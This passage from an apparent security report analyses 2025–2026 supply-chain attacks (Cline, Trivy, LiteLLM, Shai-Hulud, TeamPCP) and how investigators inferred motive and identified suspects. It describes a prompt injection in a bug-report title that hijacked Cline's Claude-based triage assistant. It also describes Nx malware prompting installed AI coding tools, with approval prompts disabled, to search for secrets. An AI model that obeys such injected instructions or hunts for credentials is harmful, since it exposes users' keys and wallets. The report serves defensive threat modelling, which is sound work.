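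The Information concluded that if the intruder was testing whether Amazon would own up, AWS had failed. That criticism is fair, but it does not show that the intruder had planned a test. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) disclosed a different CodeBuild mistake affecting four more of the company's repositories, but this does not show that the intruder had planned a test either. The intruder may have been right about Amazon's security whatever the reason for the attack.

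Quinn considers the intruder's intent "beside the point", because Amazon had shipped a destructive prompt either way. That is correct for a company deciding whether to remove 1.84.0, but less so for a team estimating how often destructive attacks will happen. The choice between backups and short-lived credentials in the worked example depended on that estimate, so how the team classifies a single incident could change which one it buys. The team could split the incident, counting it, for example, as 0.6 of an attempt to embarrass and 0.4 of an attempt to destroy, and then check whether a different split would change its decision.

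### Cline and the uninvited agent

Seven months later, an attacker sent users of the coding agent Cline a different agent, but could have sent them almost anything. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the attack to an automated assistant the company set up in December 2025 to sort bug reports. The assistant used Anthropic's Claude model, accepted reports from any GitHub user and could run commands, so an attacker could hide a prompt injection in the title of a bug report and get the assistant to run code.

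The assistant had no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache (a store of files that automated jobs reuse) with the build pipeline that published Cline's nightly versions. An attacker who controlled the assistant could plant files in the cache. When the pipeline later loaded them, the attacker's code would gain access to the company's publishing credentials.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026. The company did not act until Khan made it public on 9 February. Cline removed the assistant within half an hour and started replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, and this release remained the current version for about eight hours.

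The attacker had added a single script, which installed the latest version of OpenClaw, the open-source agent discussed earlier. Cline's own program was unchanged from the previous release. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads. Probably fewer people were affected, because automated systems also download packages and one person can download a package several times. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

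Cline called the payload benign and said that no malicious code had reached its users. A public database of malicious packages lists the release anyway, as OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026). Cline was judging the program that users received, while the database entry describes an unauthorised release. Cline's wording is a little generous, because the script installed the newest version of OpenClaw, so anyone who took over that package could have changed what Cline's users got. But the script contained no command to start OpenClaw after installing it, which limited the risk.

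The motive is best recorded as unknown. Cline names no culprit and gives no motive in its account. The payload could have been a prank to make a point about AI agents, a fan's attempt to promote OpenClaw, or an intruder's test of whether the token still worked. It could also have been the first step of a larger attack that Cline interrupted. Theft seems less likely as the immediate purpose, since the attacker could have used the same script to collect credentials. But someone else may have stolen the token before the attacker published the release. Cline credits Khan with spotting signs of compromise in its nightly builds, so someone may have had access to the pipeline before the weakness became public.

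### A wiper that looks for Iranian machines

TeamPCP is a criminal group known mainly for stealing credentials and extorting their owners. On 19 March 2026 it put malware into official releases of Trivy, a security scanner that developers run in their build pipelines. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the group used the same infrastructure days later to distribute a payload that could destroy data.

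Eriksen analysed the script, kube.py, for the security company Aikido in *CanisterWorm Gets Teeth*. The script checks whether it is running in a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that share the work of running programs) and whether the system has Iran's time zone or a Persian language setting. Both results determine what it does next.

| Where the script is running | Iranian settings | Any other settings |
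|---|---|---|
| In a Kubernetes cluster | Wipes every machine in the cluster | Installs a backdoor on every machine in the cluster |
| Outside a cluster | Deletes the machine's files | Stops without doing anything |

A later version could also spread outside clusters, partly by using stolen login keys. It wiped machines with Iranian settings and put the backdoor on the rest. These settings only roughly indicate who owns a machine, so a foreign company's server in Tehran could lose its data, while an Iranian server set to universal time and English would get the backdoor.

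Nobody has confirmed that the wiper destroyed anything. Eriksen told Krebs on Security that there was no reliable way to find out and the payload had been active only briefly over one weekend. At other times, the address that served it sent visitors to a joke video on YouTube. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2026), in *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0*, add that severe disruption to Iran's internet made it hard for outsiders to see affected systems. The lack of reported victims is therefore only weak evidence that there were none.

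The group's motive is also uncertain. According to Lumelsky and Elbaz, TeamPCP publicly presented its operations as financially motivated, but wiping a machine brings in no obvious income. The attack came during a war involving Iran, so it may have been political. Eriksen thought it might just be "their way of getting attention", since the group had been boasting on Telegram and posting junk messages from stolen GitHub accounts. But the junk messages could also have had a commercial purpose, since other experts told Krebs on Security that such messages might keep infected packages near the top of GitHub's search results.

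TeamPCP's description of itself may well be honest, since the group did steal credentials and extort victims, but it would have misled a defender who took it as a complete list of what the group might do.

### A worm that deletes when it cannot steal

The Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm packages in September 2025, and a second version appeared on 24 November. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 packages infected by the second version, which together had more than 20 million weekly downloads. Once someone installed an infected package, the worm collected credentials, published them in a public GitHub repository and used any npm token it found to infect more packages.

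The worm could also delete the user's files, but only as a last resort. It first looked for a working GitHub token on the machine. If it found none, it searched GitHub for tokens it had published from earlier victims and tried to use one. If that failed too, it looked for an npm token that would let it spread. If it had none of these, it tried to destroy everything in the user's home folder.

This order suggests that deletion was rare while the worm was spreading fastest, because a newly infected machine could usually use a token stolen from another victim. Deletion would have become more likely as GitHub removed the published tokens and their owners revoked them. The clean-up could therefore have made the worm more dangerous to anyone who installed an infected package late.

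It is also hard to count the people who lost files. Datadog Security Labs found stolen data under more than 500 GitHub accounts, while Unit 42 counted over 25,000 malicious repositories across about 350 users. Both figures measure successful theft. The worm reached the deletion step only when it had failed to publish anything from a machine, so neither count would include those victims. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, states that Shai-Hulud "has destroyed the victim's home directory", but such entries describe how malware behaves and don't establish how many people it harmed.

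The reason for the fallback is unclear. The code targeted the user's own work as well as the worm's traces, so a wish to hide evidence would not fully explain it. The motive could have been spite, or the attacker may have wanted to frustrate researchers, whose isolated test machines often contain no real credentials. The fallback also doesn't show that the thieves behind the September attack had become destructive by November, since the security company Wiz told ITPro that the second wave might involve different actors.

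### Reading motive from a payload

The conditions that trigger a deletion can reveal more about motive than the deletion itself. Shai-Hulud triggered deletion only on machines where it could neither steal nor spread, so theft was clearly the main aim. The kube.py script went straight to deletion on any machine with Iranian settings, even where it could have installed a backdoor. TeamPCP thereby gave up access that it might have sold, which suggests that it wanted destruction, or the resulting publicity, for its own sake.

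A payload shows only what the attacker had prepared at the time. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that earlier versions of kube.py spread through clusters and kept a foothold there, but did nothing destructive. An analyst who had studied only those versions would have had no reason to expect a wiper. The backdoor is even less informative. Eriksen found that it regularly checked for new programs to download and run, so its operators could use it for theft and later for destruction.

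Code is also a poor guide to whose motive it reflects. Casey distinguishes an organisation's motive from its members' motives. The script would look the same whether TeamPCP was a business in which one member wanted attention or the whole group wanted both money and attention.

A threat model should therefore allow one actor to have several motives. A team that listed TeamPCP only under theft would underestimate the risk of destruction. The model should also cover malware that deletes data when theft fails, as Shai-Hulud could. A developer who keeps no long-lived tokens on a laptop has less for such a worm to steal but is more likely to trigger the deletion, so they still need a backup of any work that exists only on the laptop.

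## Case reports: theft of credentials, money and source code

TeamPCP mostly stole credentials in 2026, and its wiper was a small part of its activity. The group used what it stole from one victim to reach the next. In March it moved this way from the Trivy scanner to LiteLLM, a Python package that many AI tools rely on. In May it obtained a copy of GitHub's internal source code through a similar chain.

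### The credentials Aqua Security missed

Aqua Security builds and releases its Trivy scanner with GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. According to Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in this setup in late February and extracted a privileged access token. Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, which the attackers used to keep their access.

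They used that access on 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC. Many developers run Trivy through a GitHub action, a ready-made step for automated jobs, and choose a version by its tag. A tag is a label that the project's owner can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on Trivy's main action to malicious code, so jobs that had used the same tag for years began running it. The attackers also released a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4. The project's normal release process then sent it to the usual download sites, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026).

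The code added to the action stole credentials before running the real scan, so each job seemed to finish normally. It read secrets from the memory of the running job. On companies' own build machines, it also searched more than 50 locations for cloud keys, login keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted the stolen data so that only the attackers could read it. If it could not reach their server, it tried to upload the encrypted data to a public repository on the victim's GitHub account.

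Aqua says it contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC the same day, but the exposure windows it lists end later. Users could download version 0.69.4 until about 21:42, and the main action remained dangerous until 05:40 the next morning, nine hours after the stated containment. A company that checked only the jobs it ran before 20:38 could have missed a theft overnight.

On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious Trivy images and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua says its commercial products were not affected, partly because it adds changes from the free version to them only after a delay and a security review.

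Sources disagree about where the first credentials came from. In CyberScoop's *Experts warn of a 'loud and aggressive' extortion wave following Trivy hack* (2026), Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, said he believed they came from outside the victim's own environment, perhaps from a partner, an outsourcing company or an engineer's personal computer. Aqua's explanation seems more likely, because it identifies a specific weakness and Aqua kept to it as its investigation went on. Boost Security Labs' *20 Days Later* (2026) also judged it "highly likely" that the attackers had reused the token stolen in February, though Boost published early, before checking every detail.

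### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The first thefts gave the group access that it used in its next attacks. From 20 March, it spread a worm through npm. The worm searched infected machines for npm tokens, identified the packages each token could publish, and published new versions containing itself. It also copied each package's original description so that the listing looked unchanged. Datadog Security Labs counted 28 infected packages from one publisher, 16 from another, and a few others. By 22 March, the worm's infrastructure was also distributing the script that wiped Iranian machines.

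The attackers next targeted the security company Checkmarx, compromising two of its GitHub actions and two of its editor extensions on 23 March. Akamai (2026) thinks they used credentials from the earlier attacks.

LiteLLM, a gateway that lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface, followed on 24 March. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame three weaknesses in their build pipeline. It installed Trivy without pinning it to a specific version, ran every step in one shared environment, and kept long-lived publishing keys there. The Trivy scanner, which only needed to read the code, therefore also had access to those keys.

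The attackers used those keys to upload two malicious versions straight to PyPI. The code in the first ran when a program used LiteLLM's gateway component. The second was more dangerous because its code ran every time Python started, whether or not anyone used LiteLLM.

Many victims would not have known that they had LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that agent frameworks, MCP servers and other AI tools could have installed it as a dependency. The company's official container image was safe because it fixed the version of each dependency. LiteLLM was an especially good target for thieves because its users tend to hold keys for several AI services. Google Threat Intelligence Group expected the incident to expose many of these keys.

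Three days later, the group released two malicious versions of Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces both the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks to a token exposed through Trivy.

About 20 days passed between the February theft and the malicious Trivy release, and the attackers used LiteLLM's keys within five days of that release. Keys that expired after an hour would probably have been useless to them in both cases. Short-lived keys would have given less protection against the npm worm, which could use a token as soon as it found one.

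### How many people downloaded LiteLLM

LiteLLM says that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch measured 46 minutes and counted 46,996 downloads in PyPI's public logs, but PyPI itself reports that the versions were available for two hours and 32 minutes and were downloaded more than 119,000 times.

PyPI's longer window is more convincing. PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine, and its figures are also consistent with each other. It estimates that LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute. At that rate, a 46-minute window would include only about 78,000 installations across all versions, well below 119,000. FutureSearch may still have counted correctly for the 46 minutes it examined.

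As with Cline's downloads, neither count gives the number of victims, and a download does not prove that the malicious code ran. Anyone checking their own records should use the widest window. LiteLLM tells users to check installations up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first malicious upload. PyPI had deleted the files by then.

### The May worm and the GitHub breach

In May, a worm known as mini Shai-Hulud targeted packages from TanStack, UiPath and Mistral AI, according to Otto's *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (2026). The attack on TanStack, which makes popular JavaScript libraries, affected OpenAI, Mistral AI, Grafana Labs and a developer of Nx Console, an extension for Visual Studio Code. The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026) reports that the intruders hacked this developer's system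 and then compromised the extension.

A GitHub employee then installed the poisoned extension, and the attackers used that employee's computer to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories (Sophos, 2026). GitHub confirmed the approximate number, removed the extension from the marketplace and isolated the computer, according to ThaiCERT's *GitHub Confirms Data Breach Caused by Malicious VS Code Extension* (2026). GitHub said it had no evidence of harm to customer information stored outside its internal repositories, which leaves open whether the copied repositories contained customer information.

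The GitHub breach can be clearly traced back to TanStack. The link between TanStack and the March thefts is weaker, so the campaign may have been two chains of attacks by the same group instead of one.

The attackers probably wanted little from the Nx Console developer's computer except the ability to publish an extension that other developers trusted. A threat model for any package or extension, however small the project, should therefore treat its publishing credentials as a main target.

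### How TeamPCP turned access into money

Google tracks TeamPCP as UNC6780 and considers it financially motivated. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May that TeamPCP had made money from what it stole by partnering with ransomware gangs and with groups that demand payment not to release stolen data. Akamai notes that one ransomware group, Vect, publicly announced such a partnership. Carmakal said in March that the attackers were working with several groups, mostly based in the United States, Canada and Britain, and called them "exceptionally aggressive". CSO Online's *Trivy supply chain breach compromises over 1,000 SaaS environments* (2026) links the extortion to Lapsus$, a name long associated with publicity-seeking data thieves.

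*AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports that Google had seen TeamPCP collect credentials for AI tools and sell them to other criminals. After the GitHub breach, the group reportedly offered the stolen repositories for more than $50,000, though this asking price does not show that anybody paid.

The group also planned to buy access. After the worm's source code appeared online in May, TeamPCP announced a contest with a prize of $1,000 in cryptocurrency for the largest supply-chain attack using it. Entrants scored points based on how often the packages they compromised were downloaded, which gave them a reason to attack the most popular ones. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) quotes the security company Dataminr as saying that the group intended to buy "all meaningful access" from the entrants. The announcement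 doesn't show that TeamPCP bought any, but if it did, it was acting as a wholesaler, buying stolen access from some criminals and selling it to others.

TeamPCP has partnered with ransomware gangs, which shows that thieves sometimes pass access to more destructive criminals. A team should therefore include some ransomware damage in its estimate for theft. The rate in the worked example, one theft in 20 leading to destruction, was an assumption, and these partnerships are not enough to estimate the true rate.

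The evidence for a financial motive is strong because it includes what the group did with the stolen credentials as well as what it said. Money does not explain everything the group did, though. On 22 March, the attackers renamed 44 of Aqua's internal repositories and gave them the description "TeamPCP Owns Aqua Security", which was bound to alert Aqua and put the attackers' own access at risk. They may have wanted attention, or thought that a reputation would attract buyers and frighten victims into paying.

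### The scale of the campaign

Estimates of the damage vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Some cover the whole campaign, while the security company CloudSEK looked only at LiteLLM. Krebs reports CloudSEK's count of organisations, and Corgea (2026) gives the number of build pipelines.

| Estimate | Who made it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 online business software environments | Carmakal, March 2026 | Environments already dealing with the attack |
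| Another 500 to 10,000 | Carmakal, March 2026 | A forecast of further victims |
| More than 1,000 organisations | FBI, August 2026 | Organisations "potentially" compromised |
| Over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes | Investigators, according to Otto | Credentials exposed and data taken |
| Hundreds of millions of dollars | Investigators, according to Otto | Clean-up costs worldwide |
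| Over 2,500 organisations | CloudSEK, according to Krebs | Organisations affected through LiteLLM |
| About 434,000 build pipelines | CloudSEK's figure, given by Corgea | Pipelines exposed through LiteLLM |

The figure of 434,000 pipelines is more than three times the number of downloads that PyPI counted. One download can serve several pipelines if a company keeps its own copy of a package, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The figure probably includes many pipelines that could have received the malicious code but never did. Krebs writes that the attack harvested secrets from the 2,500 organisations, while Corgea describes them as exposed, which is a weaker and safer claim.

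Carmakal's forecast was a guess with a very wide range, made five days after the malicious Trivy release. The FBI's figure five months later was still "more than a thousand", which neither confirms the forecast nor rules it out.

The clean-up cost is also a poor guide to what the attackers earned. One of the two suspects arrested in Australia in August is charged with dealing in criminal proceeds of $100,000 or more. The charge is unproven and the amount is a legal threshold, so the true sum could be far larger or could be nothing. But if the clean-up estimates are roughly right, victims may have spent much more on replacing credentials and checking systems than the thieves made. A team that estimates its losses from the resale price of a stolen key will underestimate them.

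### Malware that asks an AI tool for help

TeamPCP's code searched for secrets in a fixed list of places. In August 2025, attackers who compromised Nx, a popular build tool, searched more flexibly by using AI tools already installed on the victim's machine. They published malicious versions of Nx's npm packages, which looked for AI command-line tools, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted them to find files likely to contain secrets, with the tools' usual approval requests turned off. This attack was separate from the Nx Console breach nine months later.

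As in Liu and colleagues' test, the model could adapt its search to the machine, and it might find a wallet in an unexpected folder. But this part of the attack worked only if the victim had a suitable AI tool installed and signed in, and if the model complied.

The total number of secrets stolen is a poor measure of how well the technique worked, because the Nx malware also collected credentials with ordinary code. A useful success rate would be the share of machines on which the AI tool produced a usable list of files, counting only machines where the malware started the tool. Even a low rate could be worthwhile for the attackers, since adding a prompt to malware takes almost no work and the victim pays to run the model.

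Thieves have since also used AI developer tools to conceal their activity. Coker reports that Dustmaker, the credential stealer used by UNC6780, adds or alters files in the hidden project folders where coding assistants keep their settings. Developers seldom look there, and the assistants change these files often enough that another change attracts little notice.

### Emptying wallets and using stolen AI keys

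Some thieves take money directly and need neither partners nor buyers. The malicious Cursor extension that Lazzaro discussed posed as a tool for Solidity, a programming language for cryptocurrency contracts, and reportedly cost one developer about $500,000, ten times the starting price for the code in 3,800 GitHub repositories. The disguise was well chosen, because people who write Solidity are more likely than most programmers to own cryptocurrency.

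A company can cancel a stolen publishing key, but a cryptocurrency transfer is usually irreversible, so replacing credentials quickly after an attack would have done little for this developer. Keeping the wallet on a separate device would have helped much more. The same precaution would help against the Trivy malware, which also searched for wallets.

Thieves can also run AI models on stolen keys, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that the practice has cost victims hundreds of thousands in fraudulent cloud bills, and that these credentials are in demand on underground markets. Attackers can also rent the hardware directly. SiliconANGLE reports that in April 2026 an attacker used an exposed GitHub token to start high-performance graphics processors at the victim's expense.

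The evidence for resale has grown stronger during 2026. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group said only that criminals could use account-pooling tools to resell access. By September it had seen UNC6780 selling credentials for AI tools, and had found a server that stored, checked and organised more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. Thieves who check keys automatically can discard those that no longer work before a sale, so cancelling a key quickly protects its owner and lowers its price.

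A large bill shows that somebody used a key, but it doesn't reveal their motive. The user might be a reseller's customer who wanted cheap access, a criminal who wanted to use a model without revealing an identity, or even a spy. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects a China-linked espionage group, UNC6508, of running freely available models inside cloud systems it had broken into. This would have kept its prompts away from the AI companies that monitor their services for abuse. A company that sees only unexplained computing costs could have difficulty telling theft from espionage.

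### Source code and AI research

In January 2026, security researchers reported that some editor extensions were sending users' source code to servers in China. The motive is almost entirely inferred. The code could be useful to a government, a competitor, a company that wants training data or a thief looking for passwords in the files. The servers' location does not establish the motive, since people can rent servers in other countries and ordinary businesses in China use local ones.

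AI extensions make such cases harder to judge because many of them have to send code to a remote model to work, so the traffic alone may not look suspicious. An extension that sends files the user never asked about, or keeps sending them when nobody is using the assistant, is more revealing. Even then, the behaviour shows only that the extension collected too much, and other evidence is needed to establish why. Whatever the reason, a company whose code has been taken should immediately remove the extension and replace every credential in the files.

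Google bases its case for espionage by UNC6508 on a longer record. The group spent more than a year inside American and Canadian research institutions before anyone detected it, according to iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities*. Between September 2023 and November 2025, it looked for material on defence intelligence, military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, AI, unmanned vehicles, cyber warfare and medicine. Criminals could sell some of this, but the subjects and the group's patience fit a government's interests better. Google inferred the motive from this pattern, which is consistent with Casey's contrast between the quiet spy and the conspicuous vandal.

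The list of subjects suggests that AI was one interest among several, although Coker describes the campaign as specifically targeting proprietary AI research. The case is therefore weaker evidence of a special effort against AI than Coker implies. It indicates what spies want, but it is not evidence that an AI developer tool was compromised. Such a tool could still help a spy who wanted the same research, because coding agents and editor extensions can often read a laboratory's unpublished code.

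In an earlier report, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that private companies around the world and researchers had frequently tried to copy how its models work by questioning them at length. It had seen no direct attacks on leading models by government-backed hacking groups. An unexplained theft of AI work could therefore have a commercial motive, even if the material would interest a government.

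Coker reports that several extortion groups stole models, prompts, agent skills, source code and research in the second quarter of 2026, then threatened to publish them unless the owners paid. The victims included technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies in North America and Europe. SiliconANGLE reports that one healthcare organisation lost drug research and a proprietary model in this way.

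The ransom demand in these cases makes the motive unusually clear, but the thief may have a second one, since someone who demands payment can still sell a copy. The demand also reveals the theft, so extortion is likely to make up a larger share of known thefts of AI research than of all such thefts.

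## Forensic evidence: how investigators name an actor

TeamPCP is a name that a group of criminals chose for itself. Investigators had to connect attacks that happened months apart before anyone could blame the group for the thefts from Aqua Security, LiteLLM and GitHub. Police needed different evidence to charge anyone, because they had to connect the name to particular people.

### From an incident to an actor

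Many analysts break down an intrusion with the Diamond Model, which Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz published in 2013. Its four corners are the adversary, the capability they used (such as malware or a stolen password), the infrastructure that delivered or controlled it (such as servers and domains), and the victim. An analyst usually starts with the victim and some of the capability and infrastructure, and tries to identify the adversary from them.

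Analysts link incidents by pivoting, which means using one known feature of an attack to find others. In the Trivy attack, the capability was code that collected credentials, and the infrastructure included the server that received them. An analyst could look for other malware that contacted the same server, then identify that malware's victims and see what else the attackers had used against them. If several incidents share enough features, the analyst can group them into an activity cluster while the adversary is still unknown.

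The victim corner is less informative in a supply-chain compromise, because most victims are just people who installed the package. The analyst can learn more from which package the attacker chose and which victims the attacker returned to afterwards.

Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree, and they expect its quality to depend on how much time and money the investigators have and how careful the attacker was.

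Many analysts test their answers using analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. They list every plausible explanation, check each piece of evidence against all of them, and try to reject explanations instead of confirming a favourite. Even striking evidence doesn't help them choose if it fits every explanation equally well.

Analysts can easily overrate similar clues by giving each one full weight, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that two campaigns had the same operators. Both campaigns used a folder with the same strange name, which the analyst judges four times as likely if the operators were the same as if they were different. The odds rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If both campaigns also used scripts with the same strange filenames, and the analyst gives this clue equal weight,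 the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%.

That last step is valid only if the clues are independent. If the folder and the scripts came in one toolkit, anyone who copied the toolkit would have both, and the answer should stay close to 80%.

Analysts also state how confident they are in an attribution. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence defined three levels in a 2018 guide to cyber attribution. High confidence means there is no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, and only circumstantial evidence supports any alternative. Low confidence means more than half of the evidence favours one answer but there are significant gaps. Security companies use similar terms but do not always define them, so one company's "high confidence" may mean less than another's.

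Confidence can also vary within a single attribution. Trend Micro groups TeamPCP's supply-chain attacks into a cluster of its own. It gives that cluster medium-high confidence overall, but its rating varies from one wave of attacks to the next. The separate ratings help a company that was hit in only one wave.

### Which evidence is hardest to fake or share

Good evidence is hard for an outsider to fake, and different people are unlikely to have it in common. By that standard, a reasonable ranking from weakest to strongest is:

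| Evidence | How it can mislead | What makes it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of responsibility | Anyone can make one | Details that only the attacker could have known at the time |
| Code | Criminals copy, sell and publish it | A private tool with a single known user |
| Domains and certificates | Criminals share servers and sell domains | Dated records of continuous control |
| Reused passwords | Relatives share them, and strangers can read leaked ones | An unusual password that someone used before it leaked |
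| Login records | Several people can use one server or account | Close timing, and records the attacker cannot edit |
| Payments | Criminals use other people's accounts | An exchange that checked the account holder's identity |

The order is only a rough guide, because strong evidence of a lower-ranked kind can outweigh weak evidence of a higher-ranked kind. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that members of a chat server used by TeamPCP sometimes taunted victims publicly before the media reported the attacks. A claim made that early is much better evidence than one made after the news coverage, because the person at least had inside knowledge.

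A claim can also serve as a check on other evidence. Trend Micro had already grouped the attacks by their infrastructure, tools and methods when someone attacked KICS, a scanner made by Checkmarx, on 22 April 2026. An account associated with TeamPCP then boasted on X about "another very successful day at PCP inc." Because the grouping came first, the boast could not have influenced it.

Code is particularly weak evidence in TeamPCP's case. *TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape* (Morag, 2026) reports that the group copied much of its payload code and altered it only slightly, probably with help from AI. Somebody else could have copied the same originals. Anyone has also been able to use the group's worm since its source code appeared online in May, so its presence in a later attack is little evidence of who launched it.

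Encryption certificates are more useful for dating an attack than for identifying the attacker. When a website gets one, the issuer normally records it in a public log, which an attacker cannot easily backdate. The log can therefore show when a domain came into use, even if the attacker has since wiped the server.

Passwords and payments rank higher partly because they can lead to a person, whereas code and servers can keep linking attacks to one another without revealing who carried them out.

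### How Oligo extended TeamPCP's history

Lumelsky and Elbaz, of the security company Oligo, connected TeamPCP to two campaigns that defenders had tracked under other names. One was ShadowRay 2.0, a 2025 campaign that hijacked exposed clusters running Ray, software that spreads AI work across many machines. Its operators kept their tools in accounts under the name IronErn. The other was a series of attacks on exposed servers, going back to 2020, by an actor researchers called TA-NATALSTATUS.

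Much of the case depends on one domain, masscan.cloud. Its first certificates date from 11 May 2025. On 26 July, a hacked Ray cluster recorded a command to download a script from it. Other researchers had identified part of the domain as TA-NATALSTATUS's backup server. By late 2025, TeamPCP's GitHub account listed it as the group's official website. The campaigns also shared an oddly named folder and several script names.

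A shared command server is evidence of TeamPCP's connection to ShadowRay 2.0. Morag examined 185 servers hacked in the first campaign under the TeamPCP name and found that 182 had contacted the same command server. Lumelsky and Elbaz found hacked Ray clusters that had been connecting to that server since September 2025, about two months before TeamPCP opened its Telegram channel.

The investigators' most persuasive evidence is a set of login records from the code host GitLab for a different internet address. One hacked Ray cluster connected to that address from 15 October to 2 November 2025. Between 2 and 4 November, somebody used the address to log in to a GitLab account that held the campaign's control scripts. On 16 November, another hacked cluster connected to the address.

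Lumelsky and Elbaz describe these two uses as simultaneous, but their dates put the logins between the two periods of connections. This hardly weakens the case, because for the logins to have come from an unrelated customer, the address would have had to pass to that customer and return to the attackers within two weeks. Several people could still have used the same server. The attackers would have found the login records very hard to forge because GitLab kept them.

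The login records connect ShadowRay 2.0 only to the people who ran the IronErn accounts. The link to TeamPCP depends on the domain and the command server, which are easier to share. This makes the case for TeamPCP weaker than the GitLab evidence alone would suggest. It is still a good case, because otherwise one group would have had to share both with another and then advertise the domain as its own.

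### Whether the same people have been active since 2020

The evidence for the years before 2025 is thinner. The certificates for masscan.cloud begin in May 2025, so the domain cannot be used to identify who was behind an attack in 2021. For the earlier years, Lumelsky and Elbaz rely on TA-NATALSTATUS's older domain, the folder and the script names. The folder and script names may well have come from a single toolkit, in which case they should count as roughly one clue.

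Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge that they cannot tell whether TeamPCP is the old group under a new name, has some of the same operators, or worked closely with it. A further possibility is that newcomers acquired the old group's servers and tools. The main evidence fits three of these explanations as follows:

| Evidence | Same people, new name | Newcomers took over the tools | Separate groups worked together |
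|---|---|---|---|
| Shared domain in 2025 | Expected | Expected | Possible |
| Same folder and script names | Expected | Expected | Possible |
| TeamPCP's public accounts started in late 2025 | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| TeamPCP said it had "rebranded" | Expected | Possible, as a boast | Less likely |

Only the last row gives much reason to prefer the first explanation to the second, and it is the group's claim about itself. Payments or login records from before 2025 that led to a current member would be far better evidence.

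In February, Morag concluded that TeamPCP had probably emerged in late 2025, because its Telegram channel opened on 17 November and its GitHub activity started at about the same time. Morag also reported the "rebranding" message and evidence of earlier activity. This view can be reconciled with Oligo's despite the difference in dates, because the name can be new while the servers, and perhaps some of the people, are older.

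The ages of the two men arrested in August are a further reason for caution. They were 21 and 23, so both would have been teenagers in 2020. They could still have been involved in the earliest attacks, if they had any part in TeamPCP at all, but their ages make it more plausible that other people started the operation.

A company can block the old servers without resolving this uncertainty. But if it wants to estimate how patient or determined TeamPCP is, it matters whether the group has kept going for six years or is new and picked up somebody else's tools.

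### From an alias to a person

To identify a person behind TeamPCP, the threat intelligence company Flare began by searching other websites for an unusual username the group had used for a GitHub account (*Unmasking TeamPCP, King of Software Supply Chain Attacks*, 2026). The username appeared on HackerOne, a site where people report security flaws for rewards, beside what looked like a real name. It also appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, on a profile that had initials matching that name and listed masscan.cloud.

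The researchers then searched databases of leaked passwords. A password from a school email account led them to a personal email address, and from there to a social media profile and a gaming account. The gaming account's picture showed a cat in front of several computer monitors. TeamPCP had used the same picture on Telegram, and a reverse image search found no other copies.

Flare calls this a "single unbroken chain", but some of its links are much stronger than others. The picture is weak evidence on its own, because anyone can copy a picture from a public profile. The search for other copies makes coincidence less likely but doesn't rule out copying. Flare treated the match as grounds for high confidence, which is reasonable only in combination with the other evidence.

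The HackerOne profile is better evidence because it was registered in June 2025, about five months before TeamPCP's Telegram channel opened, according to KrebsOnSecurity. An impostor trying to frame this person would have had to pick the alias before it was notorious, unless they could rename the account later.

KrebsOnSecurity reached the same person partly by another route. It grouped several criminal forum accounts because they advertised the same contact details for private messages. An email address from one of them led to an older forum account, whose owner had nearly always connected from Perth, Western Australia. One of those connections belonged to a household, but an internet address cannot show which member was online, so KrebsOnSecurity narrowed it down using reused passwords and forum registrations.

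Both investigations relied on the HackerOne profile and on leaked passwords that led to the same personal email address. Their agreement therefore supports the attribution less strongly than if each had used separate evidence, though it does make a simple mistake by either less likely.

Some location evidence seemed to contradict the other evidence. KrebsOnSecurity found that a linked forum account had posted from four addresses in South Africa during 2025, and Google had also traced the group's home and mobile connections there. An investigator relying on location alone would have looked in South Africa for someone police later arrested in Perth. But messages from another linked account described a life split between two countries, which would explain both sets of records.

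Flare concluded with high confidence that this person operated the alias and led TeamPCP. Its published evidence is much stronger for the alias than for the leadership, because a username, a domain and a picture can show that someone belonged to a group but not that they led it.

### The arrests in Australia

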